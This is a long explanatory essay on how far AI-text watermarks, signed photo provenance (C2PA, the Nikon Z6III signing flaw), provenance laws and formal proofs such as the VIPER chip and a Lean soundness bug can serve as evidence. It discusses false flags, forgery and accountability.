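The first row probably matters most for policy. Even without a detector, an attacker who rewrote the whole text with another model usually removed the mark, so keeping the detector secret gives limited protection against removal. Getting a yes-or-no verdict from the detector helped the attacker somewhat, mainly because the attacker could tell when to stop.

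The study measured damage to the text with an automatic comparison rather than human readers, so some rewritten answers may have been worse than their scores suggest. Milis and colleagues also attacked their own copies of the watermarks, so a company's product might do better or worse.

OpenAI has published figures for its own text watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but in only 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed. Many people would change that much without trying to hide anything, for instance when rewriting a chatbot's draft letter in their own style.

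OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) acknowledges that text watermarking and detection are early technologies "with significant limitations". Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its mark completely. It accepts that replacing every word will, but adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point about a thorough human rewrite, but it is less convincing if another AI model did the rewriting, as in the Meta and Maryland tests.

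Gowal and colleagues at Google reply that they consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. That is a sensible aim for a company trying to label billions of ordinary images, most of which nobody will attack. It is less useful to someone trying to trace a damaging fake, because the person who made it had a reason to spend the money and effort.

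A laboratory removal rate is the chance that someone who tries to remove a watermark will succeed. The share of AI text in circulation that has no mark also depends on how many people try, how much they edit for other reasons, and how many use models that never added one. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something. OpenAI's public image checker allows for this by giving no definite conclusion when it finds no signal, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

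### Forging a mark

In the Meta and Maryland tests, attackers who got no feedback or only a verdict from the detector almost never forged a watermark, succeeding about as often as one would expect by chance. Those who saw a score for every token succeeded on up to 79 per cent of the human-written answers, so Milis and colleagues rule out releasing a fully transparent detector. Publishing an overall probability for each text would be nearly as risky, because an attacker can work out the token scores from it.

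Some forgers can learn to imitate a watermark from a large collection of marked output, without using a detector. In a separate test, such attackers forged the mark on most texts under one watermark setting, but on at most 3 per cent under the setting used in the main experiments. A company's choice of settings can therefore greatly affect people who might be falsely accused, although they will have no say in it.

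Milis and colleagues propose watermarking text with two keys and publishing only one. Each key governs about half of the tokens, so genuine watermarked text shows both signals about equally. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark strengthens only the public signal, and the company can detect the imbalance.

In tests of this design, the most effective forgers fooled the public detector on nearly every text, but the private check caught most of these forgeries. Forgers who took the private check into account still got up to 45 per cent of their texts past it. These forgers had token scores from the public key, so a detector that gave only verdicts would have helped them far less.

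Using two keys would still leave the two sides of a dispute on unequal terms. If someone forged a mark on a journalist's article, the public detector would appear to confirm that AI wrote it, and she would have to ask the AI company to run the private check. The design makes it more likely that evidence to clear her exists, but the company would hold that evidence.

Image watermarks can also be forged. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. It found that, depending on the scheme, attackers could either remove or forge the watermark without inside access. Some forgers might have a sympathetic motive. Companies may use watermarks to keep AI-generated images out of their training data, so an artist could add a forged watermark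 to genuine work to stop them from training on it.

Watermark designers may have to trade resistance to removal against resistance to forgery. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) compares two established image watermarks. Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, and Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery. The paper's new scheme verified ownership with 99 per cent accuracy under removal attacks and 96.3 per cent under forgery. But its designers ran these tests, and attackers often do better once they have had time to study a new scheme.

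### How many flags are wrong

Unmarked text can match a watermark by chance, even without an attacker. In a hypothetical example that uses the main detection and error rates OpenAI published, a group of universities checks 100,000 texts, of which 5 per cent carry a watermark. The detector finds 80 per cent of the marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

The detector correctly flags 4,000 of the 5,000 marked texts and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 unmarked ones, so 19 per cent of its 4,950 flags are false. If paraphrasing reduces detection to 20 per cent, the detector correctly flags only 1,000 marked texts but still wrongly flags 950 unmarked ones.

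| Marked texts found | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4,000 | 950 | 19% |
| 20% | 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 95 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |

An honest student's chance of being flagged stays at 1 in 100, but paraphrasing lets so many guilty students avoid a flag that nearly half of those still flagged are innocent. A university that learned to trust flags before students began paraphrasing could keep trusting them long after they became much weaker evidence.

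Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent helps a great deal, but the last two rows of the table are too optimistic because they leave the detection rate unchanged. A stricter threshold also misses more marked texts. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked texts, a detector that finds 80 per cent of marked texts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate will find about 53 per cent at 0.1 per cent. That gives about 2,655 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 3 per cent of flags are false. For paraphrased texts, the stricter threshold lowers detection from 20 to about 5 per cent, and 26 per cent of flags are false.

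The stricter threshold is still clearly better for accusing individuals, because 855 fewer innocent people face an accusation. However, it misses nearly half of the unedited watermarked texts and almost all of the paraphrased ones. A researcher who only wants to estimate how much AI text is in circulation might reasonably prefer the looser threshold and correct for the errors.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 unmarked essays during a degree has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag at the 1 per cent rate, and a 4 per cent chance at 0.1 per cent. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* considers even a 1 per cent rate unlikely to be good enough for education. Retesting the same essay with the same key doesn't help, because the count will be the same. Drafts, notes or a conversation with the student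 would provide independent evidence.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags when detectors check content on a large scale. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run detectors on most of what people share online. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag a million out of a billion unmarked images. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for holding back an earlier text detector. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company considered the error rate low for a single text but a problem at large volumes.

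### Marks on people's own writing

Some of the 4,000 correct flags in the example may also lead to unjust accusations. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose every English word. A teacher who sees the correct flag would be wrong to conclude that the student did not write the essay.

If a tenth of the correct flags came from translations like this one, another 400 people could be falsely accused of having AI write their essays, and lowering the false-positive rate would not help them. These 400 and the 950 chance matches would together make up 27 per cent of everyone flagged.

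Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate a release could put an AI signature on it. The risk seems small for light proofreading because, according to Anthropic, the mark can then exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for detection. Anthropic also states that a mark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it "heavily edited".

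In 2024, OpenAI had raised a related concern that its detector could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. A more accurate detector could make this worse, since it would identify more of these users.

Researchers generally offer a mathematical guarantee of a low false-positive rate only for text produced independently of the watermark key. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider this too narrow, because people can't realistically avoid all contact with AI text. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who quotes a chatbot's answer in an essay or revises a colleague's AI-assisted draft.

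A stricter proposed standard relies on an imaginary complete log of everything the model has written. A precise rule would state which texts are attributable to the company, given the log, and a good detector would nearly always agree with that rule. User privacy would make such a log hard for any company to keep and share. The standard is still useful because it would force a company to state what it means when the detector flags a text. For example, the rule might require a long passage to match the log before anyone could attribute the text to the model.

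### False claims of model ownership

AI companies can also use hidden marks to accuse each other of theft. Training a model is expensive, and a rival can sometimes copy its abilities by collecting its answers. Researchers have therefore designed ways for the owner to prove that a suspect model is a copy.

In a typical scheme, the owner prepares test inputs to which its own model gives unusual answers, and registers them with a secure timestamp. In a dispute, a judge runs the same inputs through the suspect model. An independent model should give different answers, so if enough answers match, the judge concludes that the suspect model is a copy.

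Designers had mostly worried about thieves who evade the test. In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), Szyller, Zhang and colleagues considered a dishonest accuser instead. They examined four schemes and found that an accuser who broke the rules for preparing the inputs could make models look stolen when they were not.

They tried this on seven independent image-recognition models, including Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. The result depends on the judge's threshold, so they tested three. All 28 combinations of scheme and model exceeded the middle threshold, which they considered realistic, and 27 exceeded even the highest. In one scheme, Rekognition matched 68.4 per cent of the registered answers, when 42.4 per cent was enough for a finding of theft.

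The timestamp did not prevent this, because it showed that the accuser had registered the inputs before the dispute, but not that the accuser had prepared them honestly. Similarly, Fujitsu's checksums could not show that Horizon had recorded the right amounts.

Szyller and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim that would also succeed against them. This works against false claims in all four schemes, and the judge could reuse the models in later disputes. But somebody has to pay for the models and find suitable training data. The judge could instead prepare the test inputs, but this suits only some of the schemes. Model developers could also train their models to resist false claims, though probably with some loss of accuracy.

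These experiments show that relying on the technical test alone is unsafe, but not that courts would convict innocent companies. A court could also look at training records and question engineers, and an honest developer should have good evidence of how it built its model. A small developer with poor records would be at greater risk, especially if the judge treated a match as close to conclusive.

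Song and Shahabi later argued that an unforgeable watermark would be strong evidence in disputes about copied models. Those studied by December 2025 were too easily lost to be useful, though Song and Shahabi conjectured that better ones are possible. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still knew of no cryptographic text watermark that was robust, fast and publicly checkable.

### Who may run the detector

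Keeping watermark detectors secret makes watermarks harder to forge, but *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objects that nobody can independently confirm the detectors' results.

The companies give more people access to image checks than to text checks. OpenAI lets anyone check images, audio files and PDFs for its marks, but is releasing its text detector to researchers first. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free checker for files and a private preview of the text detector for eligible organisations, including regulators, journalists and educational bodies. Google opened its SynthID Detector to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. According to EBU Spotlight, anyone can ask Google's Gemini chatbot to check an image or video.

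The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) permits this difference. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with EU law on marking AI output. Signatories must generally let the public check content that the public may see, but they may temporarily restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results may mislead people. The code requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates but sets no maximum.

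The restriction on text detectors may protect students from amateur accusations, since a teacher acting alone would have no detector to misuse. But the code's list of experts includes educational organisations and not students, so in a dispute over an essay, the student, who has more to lose, could not run the test that the university could.

The code gives some help to people who want to contest a result. Users of a detector must be able to download a digitally signed record with a fingerprint of the tested content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. If the university shares this record, the student can confirm that the tested essay was the one she submitted and not an altered copy or someone else's work. She still could not learn from those items how close her essay came to the threshold.

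The Meta and Maryland results suggest that a public yes-or-no detector would be a reasonable compromise for text. It gave forgers almost no help, and a company could limit queries to slow people trying to remove marks. It would also let the student test her earlier essays, including any she wrote before chatbots existed. If the detector flagged several of those, she would have a good argument that it was unreliable on her writing.

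A verdict without a score would still not show whether a text had 123 favoured tokens or 160. In the 200-token example, an unmarked text would reach 123 about once in 1,400 cases, while reaching 160 by chance would be practically impossible. That difference matters greatly to someone disputing a flag, but publishing the scores would help forgers. An independent examiner could see the scores in confidence and explain them to both sides, if the AI company gave the examiner access and someone other than the student paid.

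## Signed provenance for photographs and AI media in use

Signed provenance should be easier to contest than watermark detection, because anyone who doubts a photograph's signed manifest can test it with a free tool, while a student accused of using AI usually can't run the watermark detector that flagged her essay. But the tool's result also depends on trust lists and software settings that few viewers know about, and many photographs reach the public without a manifest.

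### How a camera signs and a viewer checks

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification for the main provenance standard, uses a camera as its example. When someone takes a picture, the camera's software writes the assertions, which can describe the device and include a thumbnail. It also computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software lists all of this in the claim, signs it with a secret key and embeds the manifest in the picture.

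Any edit changes the hash, so editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest for the new version and keeps the old one. A viewer can then follow the changes back to the camera. Software that doesn't support the standard may delete the manifest or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

A program called a validator checks the manifest. It verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. The hash has to skip the part of the file that holds the manifest, so the specification requires validators to reject a file if they find anything unexpected there.

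C2PA recommends four levels of display. The simplest shows only that a manifest is present and whether it passed a check, while the most detailed gives forensic investigators every signature. Someone who sees only the simplest display doesn't learn what the check covered.

### Trust lists and revocation

A forger can create a new key and sign anything with it, so a validator also needs a list of certificate authorities to accept. C2PA has had two such lists, one interim and one official. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the interim list closed to new certificates on 1 January 2026, but validators may still use it for older files if they distinguish its signers from those on the official list. In early 2026 the public Verify tool was still using the interim list. A file from a newly approved product could therefore pass in one tool and be marked as having an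 unknown signer in another.

An authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the key. Software can check for this by asking the authority online when someone views the picture. C2PA also allows the signing software to get the certificate's status when it signs and attach it to the file. An independent time-stamp then shows when the picture was signed, so the picture can remain valid long after its certificate has expired or been revoked.

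That rule makes sense for a stolen key. If a thief copies a newspaper's key in 2027, the pictures the newspaper signed in 2025 are still good. The rule works badly if the signing device was unreliable from the start, because the attached status will correctly record that nobody had revoked the certificate yet. A validator that reads only that status will miss any later revocation.

### The Nikon Z6III

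Nikon released a signing function for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had used a fault in one shooting mode to make the camera sign image data from another source as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that the function was technically still in beta.

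Horshack's first demonstration used a picture from a camera that could not sign images. Within weeks he also obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he did not have to crack the cryptography. The signature was genuine and the file matched its hash, but the camera had signed a false statement about where the picture came from.

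Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It later emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. According to the email, which appears in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, credentials on their existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

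Nikon was right to do this, but anyone who had signed a genuine news picture during those days lost the evidence that the camera was supposed to provide. C2PA's design allows an authority to revoke only the signatures made after a certain time. That could not have preserved the evidence for these pictures, because the fault had been there since the function's release.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Conscientious owners would therefore lose the function first, while someone who wanted to misuse it could keep it by staying offline.

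Revocation should have dealt with those cameras too, but the available validation tools did not check for it by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's files. When he turned the check on, the files failed. He asked the developers of one open-source tool, c2patool, to turn the check on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

Neither outlet reported anyone using the fault to deceive the public. Encouragingly, Horshack needed no permission to test Nikon's claim. He used his own cameras and tools anyone can download, and the company responded almost at once. Subpostmasters who doubted Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had no comparable way to examine it.

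### What Nikon and others have fixed

The service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), published on 25 August. Nikon released its next update for the camera in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes including new lens settings, renamed menu items and a correction for overexposed bursts, but doesn't mention signing. Nikon could have made an unlisted change, but it had promised to announce when the service resumed. More than 13 months after the discovery, there was no public sign of a repair.

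Some validators still make no online revocation check. In August 2026, validation code published by Google relied on the revocation status attached to the file and, if it found no usable one, recorded that it had skipped the online check. A validator from the software vendor Encypher fetches nothing from the internet by design. This helps in a dispute because two experts who use the same file, trust lists and validation time will always get the same report, but both will miss a revocation that came after the signing. A validator that works this way should at least make the skipped check obvious to the user, since a plain tick would suggest that the check had been done.

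Other manufacturers have continued to develop signing cameras. In December 2026 Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* was available to individual photographers, for still images only. Photographers need a paid licence and a compatible camera, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The system also checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a flat screen. This would make it harder to pass off an AI image by photographing a monitor, but it would not detect a staged scene, such as a real dead rat that an accuser had put on a restaurant owner's counter.

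### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Manifests are easy to lose, so companies can add backups. In a study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company combines a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint here is an approximate description of an image that changes little after small edits, which lets a database find near copies.

They list three possible results for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. That makes 75 combinations, of which they identify 60 that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 of the 60 support high confidence. In these, either a valid manifest is attached and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A fingerprint alone is never enough for high confidence, because different images can have the same one.

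The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so it does not follow that a third of images can be authenticated. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no result until C2PA is more common. The count is also based on favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the media in its own secure cloud and uses all three methods.

"High confidence" also applies only to the integrity of the file and its manifest, not to the accuracy of the signer's claims. Microsoft can vouch for images it generated and signed on its own servers, but Horshack's pug image also had a matching hash and a genuine signature. A validator that recognised Nikon's certificate and skipped the revocation check would have rated the image high-confidence.

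Young and colleagues consider high confidence unattainable for conventional cameras that sign offline. There is a good technical reason to prefer signing in the cloud, though the preference also suits Microsoft, which sells cloud services. The owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Signing on phones is more trustworthy, because Android and iOS can both report whether the signing software is running unmodified.

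The study recommends special hardware, which can protect a camera's key. But a secure chip will still sign the wrong picture if it accepts one, so designers also have to protect the path from the sensor to the chip. Nikon's failure was in what the camera accepted for signing, so better protection of the key would not have prevented it.

C2PA's newer certificates can record the signing device's security level. When Young and colleagues wrote, there was no guidance on how websites should display these levels. They recommend that validators show manifests from offline devices but discourage people from relying on them too much. Whoever designs the display must work out how to do that, which is the hardest part of the problem.

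### A trivial edit to a real photograph

In the study, a "reversal" is an attack that makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. One example requires no forgery. Suppose a bystander photographs a police officer hitting a protester, and someone who wants to discredit the picture uses an AI tool to remove a leaf from the background. The tool accurately records that AI modified the image. If a platform then checks only the watermark and labels the whole photograph as AI-generated or modified, many viewers may dismiss it.

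Every technical component has worked correctly, and the label might be literally true, but it doesn't show how much AI changed. Young and colleagues want validators to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so that viewers can see that only a leaf is missing. They also point out that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without their users realising, so a photographer could end up with the same misleading label even if no one acted maliciously.

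The advice to show the public only high-confidence results works well in the leaf example if the manifest survives, because viewers see the thumbnail and the edited area. But if a social media platform deletes the manifest and compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to a stored copy of the manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The result is then low-confidence, so a public tool that follows the advice displays nothing.

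That is better than a bare "AI" label, and the bystander would probably prefer it. However, the stored manifest may contain the thumbnail that proves her picture was real, and the public will not see that either. Forensic investigators might see it, and the study mentions that journalists and civil society groups could also use such evidence responsibly. The bystander belongs to none of these groups, so she would have to persuade one of them to take an interest, or else pay an expert.

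Companies have good reasons to restrict access, such as to avoid confusing people or helping attackers. But they could still give the same evidence, with an explanation, to a person who took or appears in a disputed picture. They could check the person's connection to the picture and limit the number of requests.

### The McConnell photographs

A fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread across social media in early July 2026. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark of the kind some AI generators add. This was a clear success for watermarking, because the tools had specific evidence of where the picture came from and nobody had to debate visual details such as shadows or fingers.

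A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph to end the speculation about his health. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability of AI, but none could prove that it was real. The absence of a watermark did not prove it either, since many AI images have none.

General AI detectors, which look for signs of AI without relying on a deliberate mark, are a poor substitute. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95 per cent of the time on undisguised output from known generators. They cite research in which ready-made detectors had a precision below 70 per cent on difficult images. They also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes can do more damage.

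Reporters can do little with an intermediate score. Journalists at a June 2026 workshop said that a 70 per cent rating did not help them, because they and their readers wanted to know whether a picture was real. A more definite answer from the same tools would have been easier to use, but the evidence for it would have been no stronger.

Schellmann and Kshirsagar's account supports the conclusion that the technology could expose the fake but could not settle whether the real photograph was genuine. It does not establish that the watermark caused the second dispute by leading people to expect that a tool could also clear the real photograph. They give no evidence about what the public believed, and rumours about the senator's health would have cast doubt on the photograph anyway.

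A signature from the camera would have been better evidence of authenticity. Young and colleagues consider signing the original the only trustworthy protection against the claim that a real image is fake. Even then, a sceptic could have asked when the photograph was taken and whether the senator's staff had staged the scene. But McConnell's office could at least choose a camera that signs its photographs and invite reporters to see him, while most people accused of faking a picture can do neither.

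### People whose cameras sign nothing

A newsroom that wants to use signed photographs may find it hard to keep the signatures. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a news organisation whose software for importing pictures removed the manifests until the supplier agreed to change it. The organisation can now preserve them internally, but its publishing system still removes them before readers see the pictures. This is one newsroom's account, so it does not show how common the problem is, but it suggests that even a willing organisation may have to do a lot of work and still depend on suppliers it does not control.

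Social media platforms also regularly remove this information. According to Schellmann and colleagues, social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to preserve it, even though people who verify news footage have long asked them to.

Some photographers deliberately avoid signing their images. News organisations send photographers into hostile places with cameras that do not support C2PA, because a government could use details in the manifest to track the photographers. Schellmann and Kshirsagar conclude that "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". Images from freelancers and from witnesses who post from ordinary phones may also have no manifest, because these people lack the equipment to create one.

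This matters more as signing spreads. Let $f$ be the share of pictures that are fake and $s$ the share of genuine pictures that carry a valid signature. If no fake is signed, the share of unsigned pictures that are fake is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}.$$

Suppose one picture in ten is fake and no fakes are signed. If 5 per cent of genuine pictures are signed, about 10 per cent of unsigned pictures are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 50 per cent of genuine pictures are signed, the fake share of unsigned pictures rises to 18 per cent, and if 90 per cent are signed, it reaches 53 per cent. Genuine pictures from older cameras that can't sign them therefore become more suspect as other photographers buy cameras that can.

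A viewer can reasonably apply the 53 per cent to unsigned pictures in general, but not to pictures from a group that has its own reason for not signing. If none of a war photographer's colleagues can safely use a signing camera, a missing signature is no evidence against any of them, and the chance of a fake is the same as it was before anyone checked for one. But the viewer has to know the reason to make this adjustment, and the news organisation may be unable to explain it without endangering the photographer.

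Young and colleagues recognise this danger and call for media literacy and research on how to display provenance, so that people do not dismiss authentic media just because it has none. They also suggest that once manifests are common, validators could display a notice when provenance cannot be established. This seems a weak remedy for someone documenting an atrocity, because a label on every unsigned picture would draw attention to the missing provenance, which people tend to misread. An editor's note about how the newsroom checked the picture would be more useful, though it takes far more work.

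Not every news organisation wants to add credentials. One established outlet declined to join C2PA because it believed its name was already a guarantee and that adding a second might weaken the first. That could be true for a famous newspaper, but a small local one with few readers outside its area has more to gain from evidence that strangers can check.

### What the laws require

Young and colleagues summarised the main laws in January 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Providers must do this as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the accepted state of the art. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher. Young and colleagues gave August 2026 as the start date for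 the requirement.

California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the route from camera to viewer. The state was still amending it when they wrote, so its later dates could move. Their summary gives this timetable:

| Starting date | Who has to act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Generative AI providers | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and give the public a detection tool |
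| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Look for standard provenance data, preserve it where feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| January 2028 | Makers of devices that record photographs, sound or video | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

Under this timetable, both laws already covered AI providers by December 2026, and California's large platforms had about a month left to prepare. The platform rule could help photographers more than any new camera, because the public can't check a signature that the platform has deleted. In the leaf example, a preserved manifest would let viewers see how small the edit was. The 2028 rule requires only an option to add provenance data, so photographers in danger could leave it off.

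But California's rule for platforms has a serious weakness. It covers provenance data in any widely adopted format from an established standards body. Young and colleagues warn that this could include ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit. Someone could change the date on a genuine picture of a current disaster to make it look years old, and a platform that displayed the altered date would make it more credible. The study recommends that platforms clearly separate signed from unsigned information, which could reduce the risk.

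The law also requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that novices can remove visible marks and that skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden ones. A provider will therefore depend heavily on the feasibility exception, and a court or regulator will need help from technical experts to decide what was feasible.

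### Marking without standards

Nemecek and colleagues argued in 2025 that requiring companies to mark AI output without setting standards for the marks produces symbolic compliance. For example, a company could use a watermark that disappears when someone crops the picture and still tell a regulator that it marks everything. An outsider without the detector could not disprove the claim.

California requires a public detection tool, so anyone can crop a marked image and check whether the tool still finds the mark. The EU's code of practice also calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, so companies and regulators can still disagree about what "low" means.

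There is a reasonable case for not setting a fixed limit on error rates. Such a limit could quickly become too lenient for images and remain impossible to meet for short texts, and Young and colleagues favour raising legal expectations gradually as the technology improves. A regulator could meet these concerns by setting separate limits for each kind of media and revising them every year. Without any limit, it is hard to see what error rate would prevent a company from claiming to comply.

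The argument applies less directly to signed manifests, because C2PA already has a detailed standard. C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which it describes as a way to hold products and certificate authorities accountable, and publishes a list of those that pass. A product that is removed from the list could lose customers. However, C2PA is an industry body, and its steering committee includes companies that remove manifests from the pictures people upload.

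## Formal proofs of hardware and neural networks

A formal proof has no error rate for companies and regulators to argue about, because it either holds or it doesn't. That makes it attractive for processors in aircraft and for AI systems with too many possible inputs to test. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the physical machine people depend on. Computer scientists have argued for nearly fifty years about how much a proof can establish about the machine itself, and in 1991 the argument led to a lawsuit against the British government.

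### What a certificate covers

A certificate requires a model of the system, a specification, and the logical steps showing that the model meets the specification. Any of the three can be wrong.

A correct proof can establish the wrong requirement. Suppose a council uses a program to sort housing applications by date. The specification requires each application in the finished list to be dated no earlier than the one before it. The program reads through the pile and deletes any application dated earlier than the last one it kept. The finished list is therefore always in order, which proves that the program meets the specification. But given applications dated 3, 1, 2 and 5 May, the program keeps those of 3 and 5 May and deletes the other two.

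The specification should also have required every applicant to appear in the list. A deleted applicant would have to read the specification to find this gap. She could do this without mathematics, but only if the council published it. Hiring a logician to check the proof would not help her, because the proof is correct.

Errors in the model a proof relies on can be harder to spot. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes an American air defence battery that failed to track an Iraqi missile in February 1991. The missile killed 28 soldiers. Investigators suspected an error of 0.0001 per cent in how the radar software represented time. A proof whose model treated time as an exact number would not have revealed this error.

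The inference can fail too, as it did in the faulty proofs in the Swiss Post voting system. Today a computer usually checks each step, often with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the two programs had unrelated faults and that the false proof needed both. His team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the fault in Lean.

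De Moura concluded that a second checker is still worth using if people keep both up to date. Paulson was less impressed, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error the main one had missed. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The proof should rule out programming mistakes in this checker, but not faults in the software that compiles and runs it. Breitner, who supervised the work, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used the new checker to test an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. The inference is now probably the most reliable part of a good certificate.

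### The VIPER chip

In the 1980s a team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory in Malvern, designed a processor for uses where a fault could kill people. They called it VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, and kept it very simple so that mathematicians could analyse it. They described it at four levels of detail and wanted to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above.

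RSRE hired researchers at Cambridge University to do the formal proofs. One of them, Avra Cohn, set out what they had and had not proved in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. Together with MacKenzie's history, her paper gives this picture of the position in 1989:

| Level | What it describes | How far the link to the level above had been checked |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction | No level above |
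| Major-state model | The sequence of events within each instruction | Complete formal proof |
| Block model | Units such as memory and the arithmetic unit | Proof unfinished |
| Gate-level design | Individual logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks |

The publicity was much less careful. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology from the Ministry of Defence, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

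Cohn objected that a proof can only be about a description of a chip, not the physical chip. Even the completed proof did not establish much. Both of the levels it compared represented the arithmetic unit by the same unexamined expression, so the proof did not depend on whether VIPER could add. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so a complete proof would not have ruled out a faulty reset.

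Cohn's team found minor errors in the top two descriptions, but the manufactured chips did not seem to have them, which suggested to Cohn that the manufacturers had worked from different documents. A proof that the verified descriptions were correct might therefore not apply to the chips. The chips were already in production when the Cambridge work on the major-state model began, and were on the market before the work on the block model. In her first attempt at formalising the block model, Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from the faulty description. She found the mistake only later, by chance.

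NASA commissioned a second opinion on VIPER from Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas. Its researchers Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt accepted only the proof linking the top two levels. They concluded that VIPER had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. MacKenzie notes that the company was developing its own verified processor and could be seen as a rival. But one of VIPER's designers, W. J. Cullyer, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of a draft.

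By then Charter was in trouble. VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and engineers preferred processors whose faults they already knew. Government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use the chip. Only one defence project had adopted it, along with a signal-control system for Australian railway crossings. Charter complained to members of parliament and the press, and in January 1991 it sued the ministry for its losses.

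The ministry fought the case hard, and Charter went bankrupt before a hearing, so the High Court never had to decide what counts as a proof.

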